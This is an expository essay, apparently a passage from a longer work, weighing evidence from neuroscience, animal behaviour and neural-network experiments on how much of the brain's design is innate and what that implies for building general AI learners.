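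The idea that the cortex repeats one circuit comes in several versions, which the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone separates in *A lightly-edited email conversation between Adam Marblestone and Holden Karnofsky* (2016). All areas might process their signals in the same way at every moment. Or they might share only a learning rule and end up computing different things after different experience. Or they might share only a format for exchanging signals. Marblestone thought the shared format was the most plausible and the shared computation the least. The shared learning rule matters most for the argument from evolution, because if it exists, learning could produce the differences between adult areas.

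John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who founded modern evolutionary psychology, and the psychologist Steven Pinker defend a rival view, evolved modularity, which holds that the mind consists of many specialised systems. Natural selection shaped each system for a problem that human ancestors faced, such as choosing a mate, avoiding predators or spotting cheats. These problems have different solutions. What makes food good to eat has nothing to do with what makes someone a good mate, so a learner with one general method would have to discover what counts as success in each case by trial and error, and some errors are fatal.

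Cosmides supported the argument with a card puzzle. Fewer than a quarter of people pick the right cards to check an abstract rule such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". About three quarters succeed when the rule concerns who may take a benefit and checking it means looking for cheats. Adults clearly reason better about some subjects than others, but they have had years of practice at spotting cheats, so the results could reflect either an inherited module or a learned skill.

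### The rewired ferrets

Experiments on ferrets provide the best-known evidence for uniformity. Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the pathway for hearing. *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) describes the surgery, performed one day after birth. The surgeons cut the auditory thalamus off from its normal input and destroyed the superior colliculus, a brainstem structure that many fibres from the eye normally reach. Some of the fibres grew into the auditory thalamus instead, which passed visual signals on to the auditory cortex. The surgery left the connections between thalamus and cortex intact, so the cortex received a new kind of activity through its usual wiring.

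Many cells in normal visual cortex respond best to edges at a particular angle. Cells that prefer the same angle form patches, and patches for different angles meet at points, like the blades of a pinwheel. When the ferrets were adults, the researchers showed them moving stripes at various angles and photographed the changes in light reflected from active tissue. The rewired auditory cortex also had patches and pinwheels. The auditory cortex of normal ferrets did not respond to the stripes. Individual rewired cells were as selective for angle as cells in normal visual cortex.

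The map was cruder, though, with 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre against 4.5 in normal visual cortex, and its patches were larger and less regular. The longer sideways connections within the cortex had also changed. A tracer injected at one point labelled about 12 patches of connected cells in both rewired and visual cortex, but only about 4 in normal auditory cortex. Roe, Pallas and colleagues, in *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*, had already found that the rewired area maps the two dimensions of the visual field, although it normally maps only one dimension, the frequency of sound.

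Members of the same laboratory then tested whether the animals could see with this cortex. They rewired one side of the brain and trained the ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds. With the normal visual pathway on that side destroyed, the ferrets still gave the response they had learned for lights. When the researchers then destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets largely stopped detecting the light but could still detect sounds. The ferrets could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones through the rewired pathway, though less sharply than through the normal one.

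In *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), the neuroscientists Tamar Makin and John Krakauer accept these results but deny that the auditory cortex took on a new function. To show that it did, they say, experimenters would have to find a computation that the area does not normally perform and show that the animal uses it. The ferrets' tasks did not require them to tell angles apart, so the angle maps may have contributed nothing to their behaviour. Makin and Krakauer suggest that the auditory cortex applied a generic operation, detecting a signal, to an unfamiliar input. The original experimenters had also suggested that the primary sensory areas perform similar operations whatever the sense.

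This objection counts against the claim that any patch of young cortex can learn to do anything. But if the areas for hearing and sight already run similar procedures, Mountcastle was right about uniformity in at least those two areas.

The experiments provide little evidence about language or planning, because both areas analyse signals from the senses. Some of the order in the new maps also came from inherited guidance, since growing fibres from the eye arrange themselves along a chemical gradient already present in the auditory thalamus. Even if cortical areas were perfectly interchangeable, that would not show that their shared procedure is short. Copying a circuit across the whole cortex adds almost nothing to the length of its description, but the circuit itself could be very intricate.

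### Regional differences and consistent placement

Parts of the cortex differ visibly. Older regions such as the hippocampus have about three layers, while the primate visual cortex has more than six. Layer thickness and cell shape also vary, and neuroscientists distinguish about 180 areas in the human cortex.

Byrnes interprets these differences as settings of one learning procedure. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (2026), he points out that the cortex changes gradually from three layers to six, with working tissue at every stage. A programmer can shrink or enlarge parts of a neural network and still have a network that learns, but nobody could turn a program that sorts lists into one that solves logic puzzles through small changes that each leave a useful program. The argument makes two unrelated designs for three-layered and six-layered cortex unlikely. It is weaker against differences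 that evolution could have added gradually to a common plan.

Marblestone expects differences of that sort. Evolution often duplicates a structure and then modifies the copy, as with the hand and the foot, and he suspects it did the same in the cortex. In 2016 nobody had a detailed wiring map that compared cortical areas, so tissue that looked uniform might have been specialised in important ways.

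By a rough calculation, a cortex made of many special parts might need about thirty times as much design information as one that repeats a single circuit, but the genome has room for either. A table giving the strength of the connection from each of 180 areas to every other has 180 × 179 = 32,220 entries, which take 32 kilobytes at one byte each. Fifty further settings for each area, such as how fast it learns, would add 18 kilobytes at two bytes per setting. If all the areas ran a common procedure that took 10 kilobytes, which is only a guess, the whole design would come to 60 kilobytes. If each area ran a separate procedure of that length, the procedures alone would take 1.8 megabytes.

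Defenders of modules also point out that functions sit in nearly the same places in everyone. Inherited connections can explain much of this. The visual cortex is at the back of the head in every human because the fibres from the visual thalamus go there, and areas that combine sight with touch tend to lie between the areas that receive them. Literate adults use nearly the same patch of cortex to recognise written words, but writing is only about 5,000 years old, so natural selection can't have built a module for it. A learned skill can end up in a predictable place if the connections around that place suit it.

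The cortex's wiring plan is still inherited. According to *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry*, the cortex begins as a sheet with common features throughout. Substances that control genes, some of which form opposing gradients, then mark out regions, and neural activity helps to form the finer structures inside each one. Two gradients that cross at right angles are enough to give every point in a sheet its own coordinates.

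Injuries are harder to interpret, because when an adult loses the ability to recognise faces after a stroke, either evolution or experience could have specialised the lost tissue. Injuries in infancy are more informative, because other tissue has years to take over. Infants sometimes recover completely, as Byrnes notes, which would be surprising if each ability needed its own inherited circuit. But other infants have lasting deficits, which suggest that one piece of cortex can't always replace another.

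### Counting cell types

Neuroscientists long expected to find most of the brain's variety of cell types in the cortex. Richard Masland, who had studied the retina's cell types, estimated in 2004 that the cortex might contain as many as 1,000. Biologists can now count types by measuring which genes are active in each of millions of cells and grouping the cells with similar activity. Related methods use slices of tissue to show where each type is located.

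In 2023, several teams used these methods to produce atlases of the whole mouse brain. They found thousands of cell types. Neurons were most varied deep in the brain, in regions such as the hypothalamus and the brainstem, which control breathing, hunger, sleep and other basic functions. The cortex, the striatum (which helps to select actions) and the cerebellum (a large structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement) consist mostly of a few cell types, repeated with modest local variations.

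Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, describe the difference with power laws. If a region has N neurons of T types, then

T = cNᵅ,

where c is a constant. In the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, α is less than 1, so the number of types grows more slowly than the number of neurons. In the hypothalamus, the brainstem and the pallidum, a group of cells below the striatum, α is greater than 1. To illustrate with made-up exponents, a region with 100 times as many neurons would have 10 times as many types if α were 0.5, and 250 times as many if it were 1.2. An exponent above 1 also means that larger regions have fewer cells of each type. That can hold only over a limited range, since every type needs at least one cell.

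Chen and Macosko think this explains how the human cortex could reach twice the size of a chimpanzee's in only 6 million years. The precursor cells that produce cortical neurons only had to multiply more, which required no new parts. At least one gene found only in humans, ARHGAP11B, makes them do so, and a single extra round of division would double their number. Such a change takes very little new design information, so it fits within even Worden's strict limit of a few kilobytes for the brain since the split from chimpanzees.

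However, the exponents come from comparing regions of the mouse brain, which gives only indirect evidence of how a region grew in another species. The BRAIN Initiative Cell Atlas Network aims to produce atlases of adult human and other primate brains on the same scale, according to The Scientist's *A New Cell Atlas Helps Researchers Navigate the Developing Brain*. The network has already released maps of the developing brain in mice, nonhuman primates and humans.

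A more basic problem is that the number of cell types is a poor measure of an algorithm's complexity. Processors built from the identical transistors that Allen and Greaves mentioned are extremely intricate, entirely because of how the transistors connect. The cortex could likewise combine a few cell types in a very complicated circuit. Conversely, a region may need many cell types just to label its connections, since a growing fibre finds its target by the molecules on the target's surface. A region with hundreds of simple reflexes would then have hundreds of cell types without any sophisticated algorithm.

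The atlases weaken the view that the cortex consists of modules made of different cell types. A defender of modules now has to argue that they differ in their wiring, or in cell variations too fine to appear as separate types in the atlases.

### The part that learns and the part that steers

Chen and Macosko interpret the two patterns as a division of labour. They credit Byrnes with the idea, so their agreement with him does not independently confirm it, although the atlases are independent of his theory.

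Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex and striatum (together about 80% of the human brain's volume), the cerebellum (about 10%), and some smaller structures. He estimates that it makes up over 90% of the brain in total. He proposes that the whole subsystem learns from scratch, meaning that its signals are at first no more useful to the animal than random ones and become useful only through experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth. It runs inherited reflexes and supplies the learning subsystem with goals and training signals.

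Learning from scratch, in this sense, allows a great deal of innate design, including the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and settings such as the speed of learning. Byrnes says that a cortex with 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 places would still qualify, though he doesn't believe it has them. The hypothesis therefore limits what kind of design evolution put into the cortex, but not how much.

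It also allows for innate behaviour. Mice have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another that makes them run. Byrnes thinks a fixed reflex like this needs its own visual system. The visual cortex may well learn to recognise birds, but experience determines which neurons do this, so the genome can't specify a connection from those neurons to the running circuit.

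Byrnes's most specific evidence concerns granule cells, tiny neurons that combine incoming signals in a huge number of ways. The human cerebellum has about 50 billion of them, more than half of all the neurons in the brain. The cells that receive their output learn which combinations are useful. The genome is too small to specify each combination, so Byrnes infers that the combinations are random within each small neighbourhood. If so, the receiving cells can't do anything useful with these signals until they have learned what the signals mean.

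That is a good argument for the cerebellum, but it applies to less of the cortex, because only some cortical areas have a layer of granule cells. The direct evidence of randomness comes from genetically identical fruit flies, which differ in the wiring of the mushroom body, a learning centre that works on similar principles. Byrnes is unsure whether experiments have shown the same in vertebrates. He says his confidence comes mostly from how well the hypothesis has helped him explain other facts about the brain. That is a reasonable ground for pursuing a theory, but others can't easily check it.

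Some researchers hold instead that evolution "pretrains" the cortex, so that it starts out with useful knowledge that learning only refines. The ferret experiments don't rule this out, since knowledge that helps with both sight and hearing could survive the rewiring.

### A simple core of intelligence

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes uses this picture of the brain to argue for a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", a learning method that nobody has yet discovered and that he thinks large language models lack. He offers the human cortex as proof that it exists. He says the cortex is more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random connections, and that the design of the whole brain has to fit in a small genome. He adds that little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, yet people invented farming, computers and rockets with the same brain they had on the African savannah.

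Byrnes also argues that a method that works on problems nobody has met before has to rely on regularities that hold almost everywhere, for instance that patterns recur and that things consist of smaller things, and that such principles are simple. He can imagine a learner based on them eventually inventing quantum mechanics, but he can't imagine a complex set of special-purpose parts doing so, because nothing in its evolutionary past would have prepared it.

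This is a serious problem for a strict version of evolved modularity. Still, a defender of modules can reply that humans reached quantum mechanics only after thousands of years of accumulated culture, and did so by extending inherited ideas of number, space and cause. A short list of principles also does not guarantee a short algorithm. "Things consist of smaller things" takes one sentence to state, but a machine needs a way to find the parts in a stream of light or sound, and that could take a long algorithm.

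Nobody knows how much machinery the cortex uses. Byrnes acknowledges that dozens of theories try to explain what its six layers do, that they disagree with one another, and that none has led to a simulation with practical uses. He doesn't take this failure as evidence of complexity, because people can overlook simple ideas for a long time. Statisticians, for example, were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others worked out an elegant framework for it. This is a fair answer to the objection, but it isn't evidence that the cortex is simple, since neuroscience would be roughly where it is whether the algorithm was short but hard to find or long and hard to untangle.

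Byrnes concedes that the arrangement of cortical areas may be complicated. He expects engineers to copy what they need of it from neuroscience, and he thinks much of it is unnecessary for intelligence. For example, people born without a cerebellum can live independently and hold a job. These cases are good evidence that the shortest design for an adequate learner is shorter than the human one, but they don't show how much shorter.

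### Evolution as a builder of teachers

Marblestone accepts much of Byrnes's account but draws a different lesson from it. In an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, he divides a learning system into its architecture, its learning rules and its training signals. He thinks AI research has largely mastered the first two and neglected the third. The heading of the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* describes the brain's "secret sauce" as its reward functions, not its architecture.

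An animal can't learn directly from survival and reproduction, because by the time it finds out it has failed, it is too late to improve. Evolution therefore had to supply intermediate rewards. Warmth and food feel good, and so do play and exploration, whose benefits come only later. Marblestone argues that humans and squirrels have much the same kind of cortex, but a human child attends to faces and voices and learns social deception, while a young squirrel attends to acorns and learns to bury nuts.

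This answers part of Tooby and Cosmides's argument. They were right that a general learner has to get its standards of success from somewhere, but evolution can provide separate standards for food, mates and predators without providing a separate learner for each.

A system can also use a simple signal to learn something much more complex. Marblestone describes a computational model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012), which starts with an innate detector for events in which one thing makes another move. The things that cause movement are often hands, so the system can use the detector's output to learn to recognise hands. People usually look at what their hands are doing, so if the system also has an innate face detector that draws its attention to eyes, it can use the positions of hands to learn to judge where someone is looking, without a built-in concept of gaze.

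Some human motives seem to require a further step. A scientist who makes a mistake in front of an admired colleague feels ashamed, but the hypothalamus contains no concept of a colleague. Byrnes proposes that groups of cells, which he calls Thought Assessors, learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. His best-developed example is laughter. Inherited circuits produce a laugh when there are mild signs of danger, such as tickling, and no serious threat. An Assessor receives signals from many neurons in the learning subsystem. Connections that help it predict the laugh persist, and the others weaken. In time it responds to jokes and awkward moments as well as tickling, so a fixed instinct applies to things that did not exist when it evolved.

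Songbirds provide some evidence that brains generate signals this elaborate. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons, which carry reward signals, respond to whether a note came out closer to or further from the memorised song. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send different signals to different compartments of the mushroom body. Marblestone admits that the theory as a whole is far from validated and expects that testing it would take very large brain-mapping projects.

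He also cites the variety of cell types in the hypothalamus and brainstem as a sign that much of the brain's evolved complexity lies in the system that trains the cortex. But much of that variety probably has nothing to do with training. Chen and Macosko's own example is swallowing, in which a brainstem circuit activates dozens of muscles in sequence and coordinates them with breathing so that food stays out of the airway. The circuit is intricate and inherited, but it is almost useless for training a cortex. The atlases don't show how much of the variety serves to control the body and how much serves to guide learning.

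### What a machine could leave out

If Marblestone is right, the human learner may have a long description mainly because of the signals that direct it towards human ends. A machine that doesn't eat needs no circuits for hunger or swallowing. Byrnes thinks social instincts are also unnecessary for general intelligence, since people differ enormously in them, and even those with little capacity for guilt can reason, plan and understand the world.

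Byrnes makes an exception for signals that help learning get started. A machine that learns by exploring the world probably needs something like curiosity, and perhaps a tendency to attend to human speech and activity. Otherwise it might spend its time finding ever deeper patterns in clouds. Byrnes expects these signals to be much easier to build than a copy of the hypothalamus. A program that detects speech would be enough to direct the machine's attention to language, and such programs already exist.

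AI developers can sometimes use a much simpler teaching signal than evolution did. Chen and Macosko give the example of AlphaZero, a program that received only +1 for a win at chess and −1 for a loss, and taught itself to play better than any human. Such a simple signal works for chess because a machine can play millions of games and lose most of them without harm. An animal that had to learn about predators this way would die the first time it lost. Some of evolution's elaborate teaching signals may therefore compensate for short and dangerous lives, which machines in simulations or data centres don't have.

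Leaving out the human signals may also make AI systems harder to align with human intentions. Chen and Macosko suggest that alignment is hard partly because these systems lack the many opposing drives that keep an animal's behaviour in balance. Developers usually add a reward based on people's judgments only after most of the training is over. A machine could match human abilities with far fewer training signals and still not share human goals. Builders who want it to care about people as humans do may have to reproduce some of the inherited complexity that it could otherwise do without.

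## Newborn animals and networks grown from a small code

Some animals inherit far more than drives and a way of learning. A colt walks within hours of birth, and a spider is ready to hunt as soon as it hatches. Zador takes such cases as signs that evolution builds finished skills into nervous systems. They are the best evidence that animals inherit a rich design. But if a short set of rules can produce that design, it doesn't need a long description.

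### Burrows that nobody taught

Two closely related North American mice dig different burrows. The deer mouse, *Peromyscus maniculatus*, digs one short tunnel to a nest. The oldfield mouse, *Peromyscus polionotus*, digs a long entrance tunnel, a nest chamber and an escape tunnel that stops just below the surface. According to the review *Peromyscus mice as a model for studying natural variation*, mice raised in laboratories for several generations still dig their own species' burrow.

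Metz, Bedford and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution and Genetics of Precocious Burrowing Behavior in Peromyscus Mice*, had oldfield mice and deer mice raise each other's pups. Fostering had no detectable effect on the pups' burrowing. Eight of 16 fostered oldfield mice dug an escape tunnel, compared with 22 of 53 raised by their own species, and fostered deer mice never dug one. Without any practice, oldfield mice built complete burrows as early as 17 days after birth, a week before they are usually weaned.

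Fostering begins after birth, so it can't rule out influences in the womb, but breeding experiments can. In *A single genetic locus lengthens deer mouse burrows via motor pattern evolution* (2023), Harringmeyer, Hu and colleagues bred a stretch of oldfield mouse DNA, less than 0.5% of the genome, into deer mice. They compared full siblings that shared a cage. Burrows averaged 11.0 centimetres long for siblings without the oldfield DNA and 13.6 centimetres for siblings with one copy.

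The team also filmed mice digging in a transparent tube. Both species used the same six movements. Oldfield mice spent more of their time digging, and 30% of their digging movements were powerful backward kicks with both hind legs, compared with 3% for deer mice. The transferred DNA raised the share of kicks from about 4% to 8% but did not measurably change the time spent digging. So part of the difference between a simple burrow and an elaborate one is simply how often a mouse makes a movement that both species inherit.

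Earlier crosses had suggested that few genetic changes were involved. Harvard MCB reports that the same laboratory traced tunnel length to three regions of the genome and found that hybrids inherit the escape tunnel separately. But the DNA that Harringmeyer and colleagues transferred accounts for less than 3 centimetres of the roughly 31-centimetre difference in tunnel length between the two species, and it is 12 million bases long, so it could contain many relevant changes. The crosses also don't show how much design goes into the digging machinery that both species share.

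### The case against clever learning

Zador starts from the amount of data artificial networks need. One system that answered questions about pictures trained on ten million labelled examples. To get as many answers, a child would have to ask a question every second, day and night, for about four months. Prominent AI researchers, including Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, concluded that children must learn mostly from unlabelled experience, by some powerful method that nobody has found yet.

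Zador accepts that such a method may exist but doubts that it could explain most animals. Many of them function well within 100,000 seconds of birth, a little more than a day, so he concludes that their skill comes mainly from wiring already in place at birth. The argument is strong for a spider that hunts before it has had any relevant experience, but weaker for an animal that has had a few days to look around, because nobody can tell by intuition how much a good learner could pick up in that time.

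He also gives an evolutionary reason to expect innate skill. Suppose that species X is born with 98% of its adult ability, while species Y is born with 50% and needs a month to learn the rest. If adults of both species are equally capable, X will win, because more of its young survive and they can breed sooner. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, express the survival part of this as

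p(t + 1) = p(t) × [1 − b(1 − c(t))],

where p(t) is the probability that an animal is still alive at time t, c(t) is how well it performs, and b is the cost of failure. To see the size of the effect, take b to be 0.05 per day. An animal that performs at 98% throughout has a 97% chance of surviving its first 30 days. One that improves steadily from 50% to 100% has a 69% chance, so species Y would need about 40% more offspring to keep up.

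The advantage disappears if learning makes adults more capable. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are. Zador expects evolution to mix innate behavior and learning, often by supplying a framework that experience fills in. When young rats first explore outside the nest, certain brain cells each become active in one place, and together they form a map. The rats inherit the ability to form a map, but its content changes with each new environment.

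Zador describes two nested loops, with evolution outside and lifetime learning inside. An artificial network usually starts with random weights, so its training has to do the work of both loops. Zador suggests that this training could just as well be called "supervised evolution". On this view, a network's need for millions of examples doesn't prove that a child has a better learning rule, because part of the child's training took place during evolution.

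### What a chick can learn from one object

Experiments on chicks tested how much a newborn could learn from a few days of experience. A chick can walk on its first day, so researchers can raise it without a parent and control everything it sees. The psychologist Justin Wood hatched 35 chicks in darkness and put each alone in a white chamber with a screen at either end. For a week, the only object in view was a virtual shape that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks become attached to a conspicuous object they see early in life and stay near it, which is called imprinting.

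In the second week, one screen showed the familiar object, usually from a new angle, while the other showed an unfamiliar one. The chicks recognised their object from all 11 new ranges of view, even when the new angle changed the picture more than switching objects would have. Wood concluded that a newborn brain already contains machinery for recognising objects from any side.

In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) tested whether a general-purpose learner could do the same. They built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine, where a virtual agent with a camera on its head moved around and recorded 80,000 pictures for each of the four conditions in which Wood had raised chicks. They trained vision transformers on these pictures. These networks cut an image into patches and learn which patches to relate to one another,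 and they start with almost no assumptions about space or objects.

The training needed no labels. Pictures taken within 300 milliseconds of each other usually show the same thing, so the network learned to give them similar codes. For the picture at time t, the error to reduce was

loss = −log { [exp(s(t, t+1)/τ) + exp(s(t, t+2)/τ)] / Σ exp(s(t, k)/τ) }.

In this one-line formula, which is the whole training signal, s is the similarity between the codes of two pictures, τ is a constant set to 0.5, and the sum runs over all the other pictures in the batch. The error falls when the codes of the next two pictures become more similar to the present picture's code and the other codes become less similar to it.

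The researchers then froze the networks and trained a simple classifier on their codes to tell the two objects apart. Transformers of all four sizes matched or outperformed the chicks, though the smallest did worse than the others. This test favoured the networks because the classifier saw labelled pictures from 11 of the 12 ranges of view. With labels from only one range, the networks still did about as well as the chicks.

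Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, removed the labels. They added a part that learned to redraw pictures of the familiar object, then checked whether it made larger errors on the unfamiliar one. The errors were larger for three of the four transformer sizes.

Whether the networks needed more data than the chicks depends on whether one counts repeated presentations of the same picture. If a brain takes in ten pictures a second, a chick that sleeps half the time receives about 3 million in its first week. The networks had only 80,000 pictures but went through them 100 times, for a total of 8 million presentations. The comparison shows that a generic learner doesn't need a richer world than the chick had, but not that it learns as much as a chick does from each picture.

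The 2024 experiments also compared learning with built-in structure. Convolutional networks build in a useful assumption about images. Each unit processes a small patch, and the same weights apply across the whole picture, so a pattern learned in one corner is recognisable in another. An untrained 10-layer convolutional network produced codes that let a classifier score 60.1%, where guessing would score 50%. An untrained 34-layer network scored 76.1%. Its extra built-in structure left less to learn, and training with one method added only 4.2 points, bringing it to 80.3%. The same method raised the 10-layer network to 88.9%.

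The choice of learning rule made only a moderate difference. Five methods of learning without labels all succeeded, scoring between 68.5% and 82.6%. A method that trains each part of the network separately also succeeded. It does not send error signals back through all the layers, which most artificial networks do and brains may be unable to do.

Wood and colleagues now say that general machinery for learning from sequences of images can explain the chicks' behaviour, without innate knowledge of how objects look from different sides. That would leave evolution with one less thing to build in. But the models may succeed in a different way from chicks, and the task involves only two objects. Networks trained on head-camera recordings of adults' daily lives did about as well as those trained in the bare chamber, so the task may require little more than a large number of views.

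Other experiments show that chicks depend on experience for this ability. When objects move too fast or too jerkily, chicks form distorted memories of them or fail to recognise them later. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks learned to recognise solid-looking objects but failed with line drawings of the same objects. Even an animal that walks on its first day has to learn to see, at least in part. It doesn't have to learn to walk or to become attached to a parent, and the models did not test those abilities.

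### Learning before birth

A newborn's visual system is already organised. Its early stages respond to edges and its later stages to shapes, and cells at each stage take in a larger part of the scene than those at the stage before. The genome may not specify all of this, because waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina before birth, and the brain could learn from them.

In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) trained transformers on up to 160,000 simulated pictures of such waves, with settings based on recordings from chicks. The training signal was again closeness in time. The networks had none of the three features before training and all three afterward, and training on more waves made each feature stronger.

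The study compared the networks with simple templates, such as an ideal pattern of responses to lines at different angles, rather than with recordings from newborn brains. It therefore shows that this organisation can be learned before birth, but doesn't establish whether animals learn it that way. Learning from retinal waves would also still depend on inheritance, because the genome has to build a retina that produces them. But a wave generator and a general learning rule may take far less information to specify than the finished wiring, so organisation that is present at birth need not be written out in the genome.

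Retinal waves can't explain how an animal knows how to dig an escape tunnel, because nothing in the womb resembles digging one. The rules that wire the brain must contain the information for such skills.

### The genomic bottleneck algorithm

Shuvaev and colleagues, who include Zador, wanted to know whether a small code can specify a network that performs well as soon as it exists. Their algorithm uses two artificial networks. A large one performs the task and plays the part of the brain. A small one generates the large one's weights and plays the part of the genome. The procedure has five steps:

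1. Give every neuron in the large network a label made of binary digits.
2. Start the large network with random weights and train it briefly on its task.
3. Train the small network to predict these weights. Its input is the labels of two neurons, and its output is the strength of the connection between them.
4. Replace all the large network's weights with the small network's predictions.
5. Train the large network briefly from this new starting point, then return to step 3.

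The small network has too few adjustable numbers to store each connection separately, so it has to encode regularities in the wiring. After many rounds, the researchers use the small network to generate a large one, which they test without further training.

Their simplest task was to recognise handwritten digits in pictures of 28 by 28 pixels. The large network had 784 inputs, 800 neurons in the middle and 10 outputs. Counting one threshold for each neuron after the inputs, it had

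784 × 800 + 800 × 10 + 810 = 636,010 adjustable numbers.

Each neuron's label had ten digits. For a pixel, five gave its column and five its row. A pair of neurons therefore supplied 20 inputs to the small network, which passed them through layers of 30 and 10 units to a single output. That takes (20 × 30 + 30) + (30 × 10 + 10) + (10 + 1) = 951 numbers. The researchers used one such network for each of the two sets of connections, a third network with 61 numbers for the thresholds of the middle neurons, and 10 uncompressed thresholds for the outputs. The whole "genome" came to

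2 × 951 + 61 + 10 = 1,973 numbers,

which is 322 times fewer than the network it generated. After 500 rounds, the generated network identified 94% of new digits correctly before any training of its own. Guessing gives 10%, and a fully trained network reached about 98%. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, accuracy fell to the level of guessing, so the code had captured the arrangement of the connections and not just their typical strengths.

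| Task | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy when fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs of ten kinds of thing | 92 times | 76% | 89% |
| Colour photographs of ten kinds of thing | 361 times | 56% | 89% |

In a video game about shooting down enemy ships, the generated network played almost perfectly from the first game at compressions of up to about 3,500 times. The control network for a simulated running animal could be compressed less because it had only 6,092 numbers. Ordinary training often produced animals that slid along on their backs or tumbled on their heads, which earned as much reward as running, but animals grown from a code compressed by a factor of 4.9 ran normally. When the researchers increased gravity by half, these animals also adapted much faster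 than ones that started with a full copy of the uncompressed weights.

The researchers had hoped that a small code would help with new tasks by keeping only what is generally useful, but the results were mixed. A code learned from digits slightly slowed learning on pictures of clothing. A code learned from the colour photographs cut training on pictures of house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one, which was as good as copying all the original weights. When the researchers transferred only the first two layers, the code worked better than a direct copy. Transferring only the last two layers, which are specific to the original task, was worse than starting with random weights.

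These experiments show that a short description can produce a working skill. They are weaker evidence of how far real brains can be compressed. Standard methods can delete 90% of a typical network's weights with little loss of accuracy, so some of the compression only removes weights the network didn't need. The compression factors are also far below the 600,000 or more that separates the human genome from a full list of the brain's connections. But Shuvaev and colleagues point out that the smallest possible code grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. Labels for 10¹¹ neurons need 37 binary digits each, so a small network of the same design would take two labels as its 74 inputs and have about 2,600 adjustable numbers. It could assign a strength to every possible connection in a human brain, but nobody has shown that such a small code could make those strengths useful.

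We also can't learn from the algorithm how hard such a code is to find. It copies what the large network has learned back into the code, whereas animals can't write their experience into their genes. Natural selection has to find good wiring rules without that help, so its search is far slower.

### Networks that never learned

Some researchers have tested how closely a network can match the brain through its layout alone, with no inherited weights. Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner compared recordings from monkey and human brains with dozens of very wide networks with random weights. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, the convolutional ones came close to standard trained networks at predicting how the visual system responds to images. Kuhn et al. (2025), in *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment*,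 used a computer search to find layouts that, with random weights, matched the brain better than trained classifiers did.

If these results hold, much of the resemblance between artificial networks and visual cortex comes from a prior that takes only a few lines to describe. Wang and Ponce (2025), in *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, interpret the Kazemian study similarly. However, researchers usually make such comparisons by fitting a weighted sum of the network's units to recorded brain activity, and a very wide network gives them very many units to fit.

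A network can also resemble the brain without being able to do anything useful. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026), an untrained convolutional network matched the first visual area of the human cortex better than a trained one did, but it classified only 10% of test images correctly, compared with 75% for the trained network. Even the better match was weak, with a correlation of 0.053, where 1 is perfect. Findings in this area can also be fragile. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (Leutenegger, 2026) made a similar comparison, but a correction in August 2026 withdrew support for its central finding.

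The untrained networks in the chick experiments are better evidence because they helped with an actual task. They scored 76.1%, which shows that layout alone can do some of the processing needed for seeing, although a trained classifier still had to read the answer from the networks' codes.

### What innate skill adds to a learner

Innate skills make the learner's description longer, since the initial wiring is part of the learner. The bottleneck experiments allow a rough estimate of how much longer. At four bytes per number, the code for recognising digits takes about 8 kilobytes. The part of the genome that describes the brain, perhaps 5 to 25 megabytes, could hold between 600 and 3,000 codes of that size. Digging a burrow may need a much longer code than recognising digits, or a shorter one if it reuses circuits for walking and scratching. Still, a large repertoire of innate behaviour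 is compatible with a small genome, and each new skill may add little to the description.

An animal's inherited design could still be long because it contains hundreds of separate skills. But those skills are mostly irrelevant to human-level thinking, since a learner could lose burrowing or web-building and keep its ability to learn other things.

Inherited wiring matters more to the argument from evolution if it helps an animal learn, as Zador believes it often does. The evidence from artificial networks is mixed. On the colour photographs, the generated networks started ahead of random ones, but improved no faster than random ones did from the same accuracy. They learned faster only when the task changed to a related one, such as reading house numbers. Shuvaev and colleagues conclude that good performance at birth and fast learning may be separate properties, and that evolution probably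 favours both.

### Why humans are born helpless

If selection favours competence at birth, the long immaturity of humans seems puzzling. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that their survival model doesn't explain why young mammals are helpless.

Parental care could be much of the explanation. In the earlier example, an animal that had to learn for a month had a 69% chance of surviving it. If parents prevent nine-tenths of the deaths that incompetence would cause, b falls from 0.05 to 0.005 and the chance rises to 96%. Being born capable would then add less than four percentage points. A modest gain in adult ability could outweigh that benefit, so a species whose parents protect their young this well can rely much more on learning.

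This makes the precocious animals a poor guide to humans. They show what evolution does when the young must cope soon after birth and the problems stay the same from one generation to the next. Children, with years of protection, can learn skills that are too new to be innate, such as reading and mathematics.

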